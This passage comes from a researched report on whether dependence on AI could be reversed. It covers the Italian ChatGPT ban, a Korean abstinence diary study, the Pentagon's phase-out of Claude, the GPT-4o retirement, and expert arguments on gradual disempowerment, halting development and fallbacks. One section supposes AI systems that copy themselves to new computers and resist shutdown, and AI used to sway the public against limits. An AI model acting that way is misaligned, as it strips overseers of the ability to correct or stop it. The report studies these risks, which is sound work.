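1 ÷ (15 × 12) ≈ 0.6%

Investors more likely feared further restrictions on AI in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues raise this possibility, which would also explain why the exposed companies' shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. Their study found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole, so its estimate measures how some companies did relative to others, not how much the country lost.

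### Ten people without language models

Italians who lost ChatGPT could still use other AI tools, but Oh and colleagues asked people in South Korea to give up all language models for four consecutive working days. They recruited 11 frequent users who scored as dependent on a questionnaire, and dropped one who did not follow the rules. The remaining ten were six university students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. All but the teacher were between 22 and 26.

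The participants promised not to use the models, and could install a browser extension to block access if they found this hard. They wrote at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted a model's help, and afterwards gave an interview that lasted about an hour.

Most people who lost access to the models managed by working more slowly or accepting worse results. Searching the web felt like hard work to people who were used to asking a question and getting an answer. A computer science student stopped polishing the English in emails to her professor. An English teacher underestimated how long it would take to find materials and had to rearrange her schedule or work late. Several were reluctant to ask for help because they did not want to be a burden, though two who asked found people more useful than the models.

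Some participants also saw benefits. They understood their work better because they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt the results were their own. But all ten believed language models had held back their skills, and the junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

Oh and colleagues conclude that language models have become part of the infrastructure of this kind of work, and that the problems came more from routines built around the models than from personal failings. Their study is a good source of ideas about how dependence feels, but it has no comparison group and no measure of the work itself. The researchers chose people who already relied heavily on AI and, unlike the trials with students and programmers, did not test anyone's skills.

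The study probably understates the difficulty because participants could avoid tasks for which they relied on AI. An engineering student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Other participants put tasks off until the four days were over, much as Spanish shoppers did during the blackout.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

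A much larger withdrawal took place in 2026, when the US Department of Defense removed Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The government and the military had used Claude since 2024. It was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025.

Claude was also built into Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, officials fed data from Maven into Claude and other language models to identify possible targets, and often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

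The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. On 5 March, as Fortune (2026) reported, the Pentagon said it had formally told Anthropic that the company was a "supply chain risk". The government normally reserves this label for companies from countries that threaten the United States. The label also obliged defence contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work.

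The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order. Commanders told the Washington Post that they would keep using Claude until they had a workable replacement, according to Futurism's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*. A Pentagon memo in March allowed exemptions for mission-critical uses. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's essential-use test, except that the Pentagon decided on its own exemptions, whereas under the Protocol the other member countries decide.

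Replacements already existed. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI all had defence contracts, and that xAI had been approved for classified work that week. Even so, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

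Reuters described the difficulties in a March report carried by Military Times. Any new model needed certification for military networks, and Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said this could take 12 to 18 months when one system replaced another. Developers had also built prompts and automated tasks in Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Other staff stood to lose AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) they had built to search large amounts of data. People in some offices went back to searching by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

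Many users also hoped that the ban would not last. Some staff deliberately delayed the change, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, expecting a settlement. Officials and contractors discussed whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Private companies were less able to delay. An investor told CNBC that ten defence start-ups in his fund's portfolio had already stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

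The courts kept the outcome uncertain for months. On 27 August, the day the six months ran out, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the wider government restrictions. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two to one. Anthropic could still appeal, according to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology.

The Pentagon missed its deadline by more than five weeks. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

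Officials and the BBC's sources give different accounts of Claude's use in Maven. Michael said that all Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". But several people told the BBC that staff had used Claude throughout the dispute, particularly for intelligence and partly through Maven. They said the department was still using it for intelligence and for operations against Iran in the week before the October statement. Both accounts could be true if Claude left Maven in the summer and analysts kept using it elsewhere. The BBC's sources do not say when Claude left Maven, and nobody has published records that would settle it.

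If the October statement is accurate, the removal took a little over seven months. That is slow for software accessed over a network, but faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested for certification alone. His figure was one contractor's estimate, and the department had strong reasons to hurry. It also helped that xAI had its approval before the removal began. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, nevertheless told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

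It is less clear whether the new models are as good as Claude. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that xAI's model, Grok, often gave different answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both had an interest in what they said, since the contractor faced the work of replacing Claude and Michael was defending the decision to remove it. The models had also improved in the six months between their remarks. The Pentagon has not published a measurement of the change in performance or the total cost of the switch.

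Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. He blamed the restrictions on the military's AI platform more than the models it offered. He could not build agents there or connect the platform to his email.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, and it now uses several. Another defence official had told his team not to bring him any work they had not run through AI at least once. The Pentagon's use of AI appears to have grown while it was replacing a supplier.

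### GPT-4o and its users

The best-known withdrawal of a model that people had become attached to came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT. These included GPT-4o, which had been the usual choice for more than a year. GPT-5 did better on most technical tests, but many users objected immediately. Some had adapted their work to GPT-4o, while others missed its warm, flattering manner and wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

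The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI had said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people would have liked to keep it, since users of the free version could no longer select it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users is likely to be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

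Some GPT-4o users were clearly unhappy with GPT-5, even though it was more capable and cost them the same. The usual measures of substitution miss this loss of enjoyment, which counts towards dependence as much as a loss of output. Nobody knows how many users felt this way or for how long. People who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to post about it, and no study appears to have followed GPT-4o's users over the next few months.

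The case also differs from a ban because the company could reverse its decision at once, and it had reason to, since upset subscribers could leave for a competitor. A regulator that withdrew a model would face the same complaints with less reason to give in, and users would probably have to switch to another company's model.

### Withdrawals that nobody has tried

| Case | What users lost | For how long | What they used instead | Measured effect |
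|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT | Four weeks | VPNs, other AI tools or their own skills | Developers' output unchanged, or 6.4% lower |
| South Korean diary study | All language models | Four working days | Web searches and other people, or they put the work off | None; users described slower work and lower standards |
| Pentagon, 2026 | Claude | Since early October at the latest | Other companies' models; sometimes Excel | None published |
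| GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026 | One model | A few days, then permanently | GPT-5 and its successors | None |

All these withdrawals either ended quickly or replaced one model with another. The ten people in South Korea were the only ones who agreed to give up every language model, and knew they would get them back the following week. The Pentagon's change is meant to last, but its staff kept the capabilities Claude had provided.

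Italy's ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release. Few employers had reorganised a department around it by then, and almost everyone who used it at work had done the same job without it the year before. The small effect on Italian programmers therefore reflects an early stage of dependence, and a ban today could have a much larger effect.

Nobody has yet observed an organisation that dismissed staff, gave their work to AI and then lost access to every comparable model. Nor has a whole industry lost AI at once, which would leave no firm able to pass its work to another that still had it.

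Researchers could test some of this. A large employer could choose 20 of 40 similar offices at random, withdraw all language models from them for a year, and compare the quality and cost of their work with those of the other 20. Participation would have to be compulsory, because the offices that relied on AI most would probably drop out if they could, just as the engineering student would have done in a week with a coding assignment.

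## Expert arguments on whether dependence on AI could be reversed

Nobody has run such a trial, so claims that society could or could not give up AI rest on premises about how the technology will develop and how institutions will respond. These arguments are weaker evidence than a blackout or a phase-out because nobody can yet check the most important premises. They are still useful for working out what would have to be true for dependence on AI to become permanent.

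### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't require AI systems to rebel or even to malfunction. In outline:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army.
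2. AI could come to do almost all of this work better or more cheaply than people.
3. Institutions that no longer need people would have less reason to serve them, and people would have less power to insist.
4. Companies and countries that hold back would lose ground to those that don't.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that grow rich on AI can pay for lobbying against limits on it.

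Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over society, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

The third step matters most for reversal. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has little to gain from giving work back to its citizens, and the citizens have lost their usual ways of forcing it to. Workers can't stop production by striking if machines do the work, and soldiers can't refuse orders that go to drones.

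Kulveit and colleagues find some historical evidence for this step in "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to pay less attention to their citizens because they need less from them. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so this kind of income may do less harm where strong institutions already exist.

The second step has no precedent. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, while factories adopted electric motors and offices adopted computers. A sceptic can take this as a sign that automation always creates new work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI could compete with people in nearly all mental work. Even if AI could do nearly all mental work, people could still stop production by refusing to do any essential tasks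 that needed them.

Warning signs might also come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do every task. If actual wages followed that path, workers would be doing well during the years when a correction was easiest, and few would ask for one.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several limits, such as compulsory human oversight of important decisions and higher taxes on income from AI, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. Sharing out the profits through state payments would give people an income, but the state can threaten to stop it.

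### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, asks why people could not deal with these problems as they emerged. It adds that handing decisions to AI might be an improvement if the AI pursued what people want, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit responds by asking how people would come to have such an AI. On the current path, its builder would probably be a company or a government, which might not want it to help citizens limit the builder's power. Even a handover that went well would leave people more dependent on AI than before.

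Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition. In their account, every feedback makes the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe with little resistance. Jedlička considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

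Jedlička argues that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls such a break a "social singularity". A sound bank can fail in a similar way if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The history of CFCs partly supports his argument, because American shoppers began to abandon CFC sprays over a theory that was still disputed, although they had cheap alternatives.

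But expectations can also deepen dependence. Kulveit and colleagues describe students and employers who stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, which leaves fewer people able to do the work without AI. Jedlička himself lists lock-in among the forces that could redirect AI's future. He is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider public resistance but expect competition to weaken it. They still think that people can intervene now. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

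*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation from permanent loss. Handing work to AI is reversible if people still have the right to take it back, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The Pentagon had all three when it removed Claude, though its replacements were other AI models. A company that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work may still have the right to end its AI contract but have nothing to replace the AI with.

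### Halting development or withdrawing AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided it had become too dangerous. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. He proposes a treaty banning the training of any model that uses more than a set amount of computing. Governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade.

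Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a treaty unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can survive without human help |
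| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; societal dependence and public support; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett places dependence only in the middle group. He thinks it would not make a treaty technically impossible, but would make the immediate losses from restraint more visible to voters than the risks. He also expects dependence and the political influence of AI companies to reinforce each other. His ratings are his own judgement and are not derived from data.

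The treaty would stop companies from training more powerful models while letting people keep the ones they have. A bank could still draft letters with its current model, and a programmer could keep using a coding assistant. Society would lose only the improvements that future models would have brought, rather than everything AI adds, as it would in a full withdrawal. A society could therefore be too dependent on AI to give it up and still be able to stop developing more powerful models.

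Training a model is also much easier to police than running one. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. This advantage may not last. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take 100 chips after about six years at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster one.

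Two things could turn a halt into something closer to a withdrawal. First, if rival governments did not trust the monitoring, they might insist on switching the chips off, which would also end everyday use. Second, the plan allows existing models to keep running only because Barnett considers none of them catastrophically dangerous. His definition includes any system that could substantially help to develop a dangerous one. As AI systems do more AI research, governments may disagree about which systems meet this definition.

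Companies are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, so investors would lose money even if a halt worked as planned. Like the groups that made the car hard to change in Collingridge's example, these investors would have a reason to resist, although compensation could win some of them over.

### Does slow adoption leave time to correct?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has far more time. They restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), arguing that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Companies must first turn a model into useful products, then users must learn to work with them, and finally organisations and laws must adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a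 World Bank conference, Narayanan said he expects the full effects to unfold over decades.

They accept that companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but distinguish this from real adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and neither measures how much people who used these tools relied on them.

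*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't make it similar to earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this. Barnett wrote in 2026 that AI companies were racing to automate their own research.

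Slow adoption may not make AI easier to abandon. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of slow adoption is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. Inertia that delays an organisation's adoption of AI by ten years could also keep the organisation using it for the next thirty.

Whether slow adoption helps depends on when the harm becomes clear. Suppose organisations adopt AI at a steady rate, over either 5 years or 30. If the harm becomes clear 10 years after the first adoption, slow adoption is better, because only a third of organisations will have adopted AI by then and used it for an average of 5 years. With fast adoption, all of them will have used it for an average of 7.5 years.

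The answer changes if the harm appears only once half of all organisations use AI. With fast adoption, this happens after 2.5 years, when the average user has had AI for 15 months and most staff remember how they worked before. With slow adoption, it takes 15 years, and the average user has had AI for 7.5 years. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear is this kind of harm, since it depends on how much of society's work AI does. Slow adoption would give researchers more time to foresee it, but workers would also have more time to lose their old skills.

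Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that extra time is useful only if governments act. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recommend resilience over trying to keep powerful models out of people's hands. Resilience means defences that limit the damage from AI wherever it comes from, such as better computer security in hospitals and schools. They concede that this needs many public bodies to work together, which the US government is bad at. By correction they mean better rules and stronger defences to control AI's harms. They do not expect anyone to give AI up, so their optimism does not extend to ending dependence on it.

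### How AI differs from earlier general technologies

Anyone who has the files that define an AI model can copy them, which is not possible with a power station. Barnett puts the size of the leading freely available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Developers also make many copies during training. Nobody has yet found a way for one country to prove to another that every copy of a model is gone.

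How much surviving copies of a model matter depends on the reason for withdrawing AI. The ozone layer can recover even if a few repairers keep using old CFCs. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one surviving copy might defeat the purpose of a ban. A hidden copy could not serve a whole country, because that takes large data centres. A government could therefore end most people's dependence on AI without removing the danger that led it to act.

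Unlike any earlier technology, AI could also take part in the decision to withdraw it. A ministry that drafts its laws and analyses its budget with AI would probably use AI to plan the withdrawal. Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws and administration could become too complex for people to follow without AI, so officials could not resume the work themselves even if no AI system tried to stop them. Barnett adds that AI companies might use their own systems to persuade the public to oppose limits on AI.

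More speculatively, he considers dangerous systems that could copy themselves to new computers and resist shutdown. He cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, on shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Either measure would harm society far more than losing AI would. No government has yet faced a problem on this scale, so nobody knows how well these measures would work.

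Other differences make AI easier to withdraw. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) describes how the most advanced chips depend on a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on factories led by TSMC's in Taiwan. Nobody controls the supply of coal or electricity in this way. Companies also replace AI hardware far more often than power plants, and they keep most of it in large data centres that governments can find.

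Kapoor and Narayanan disagree that AI has a useful bottleneck. They argue that it has no physical equivalent to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, since its methods are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. They and Barnett are partly talking about different things. Chips limit who can train a leading model or serve millions of users, but not who can run a model that is already public. Controlling chips is therefore better suited to halting development or ending mass use than to eliminating a model.

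Competing models are similar enough that most users can change supplier, as the Pentagon did. This reduces dependence on any one company but makes AI as a whole harder to give up. If one country banned AI services, its citizens could download a foreign model only a few months behind the best.

The factor that most favours reversing dependence on AI may be that the dependence is recent. Most people who use AI at work did similar work without it four years ago, though this advantage will shrink as they retire. Girard and colleagues describe a similar "ratchet" in computing generally, in which digital tools allow a society to organise itself in more complex ways and the society then can't manage without them.

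### Ways to keep reversal possible

The simplest precaution is a fallback that works without AI. There is evidence that fallbacks help when computers suddenly fail. In March 2019 ransomware disabled computers throughout the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Staff kept some plants running by hand, in places with help from retired workers who remembered the old methods, but other production lines had to stop. Jaguar Land Rover, by contrast, had no manual method to fall back on.

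A fallback for AI would also need enough people. Suppose an insurer once had 100 claims handlers and now has 20 who supervise an AI system. Without the system, those 20 could process about a fifth of the claims. The insurer is unlikely to keep paying the other 80, so a realistic plan would specify which claims to handle first and how to recruit more staff.

Regular practice without AI would help those people stay competent. The US Navy's return to celestial navigation suggests that modest training can maintain a backup skill, but the trials of AI with doctors and students did not test whether regular unaided practice preserves a skill over years. Practice also takes up working time. An hour a week is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, which puts a firm that pays for it at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. A rule requiring practice across a whole profession would remove that disadvantage. Aviation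 authorities have a similar rule that requires every pilot to have recent flying experience.

Using several suppliers protects an organisation if one of them fails or withdraws its service. It helps less if all the suppliers rent the same data centres or buy the same chips. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions sharing models or infrastructure could all fail at once.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, work out how to move their data and services, and test the plan. The law covers AI when a supplier provides it as a digital service for such a function. It is too recent to have produced much evidence from firms that have actually left a supplier.

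Earlier experience suggests that even a well-prepared exit can go badly. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their online accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million. TSB had chosen the date and prepared a replacement, but a bank that suddenly lost its AI supplier might have done neither. If several banks had to leave the same supplier at once, they might also find that they had all planned to use the same alternative.

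An exit plan of this kind usually moves a bank to another supplier. To make it a plan for leaving AI, the bank would have to name the people who would do the work, and regulators would have to test whether those people could do it.

Barnett's proposals would preserve a government's ability to halt development. He recommends tracking AI chips, building location checks into new ones and limiting chip production to a few producers. He also wants small users to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. As a precedent for inspections, he cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties are evidence that rivals can agree to inspections, though software is much easier to copy than missiles.

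These measures conflict with the advice to use several suppliers. If a few companies own nearly all the chips, a government can stop training by controlling a few dozen buildings, but a failure at one company would affect far more users. The owners would also gain political influence, which Barnett himself lists among the threats to restraint. A government could reduce the conflict by requiring large data centres to serve competing AI companies, but it would then have to regulate the data centres' owners more closely.
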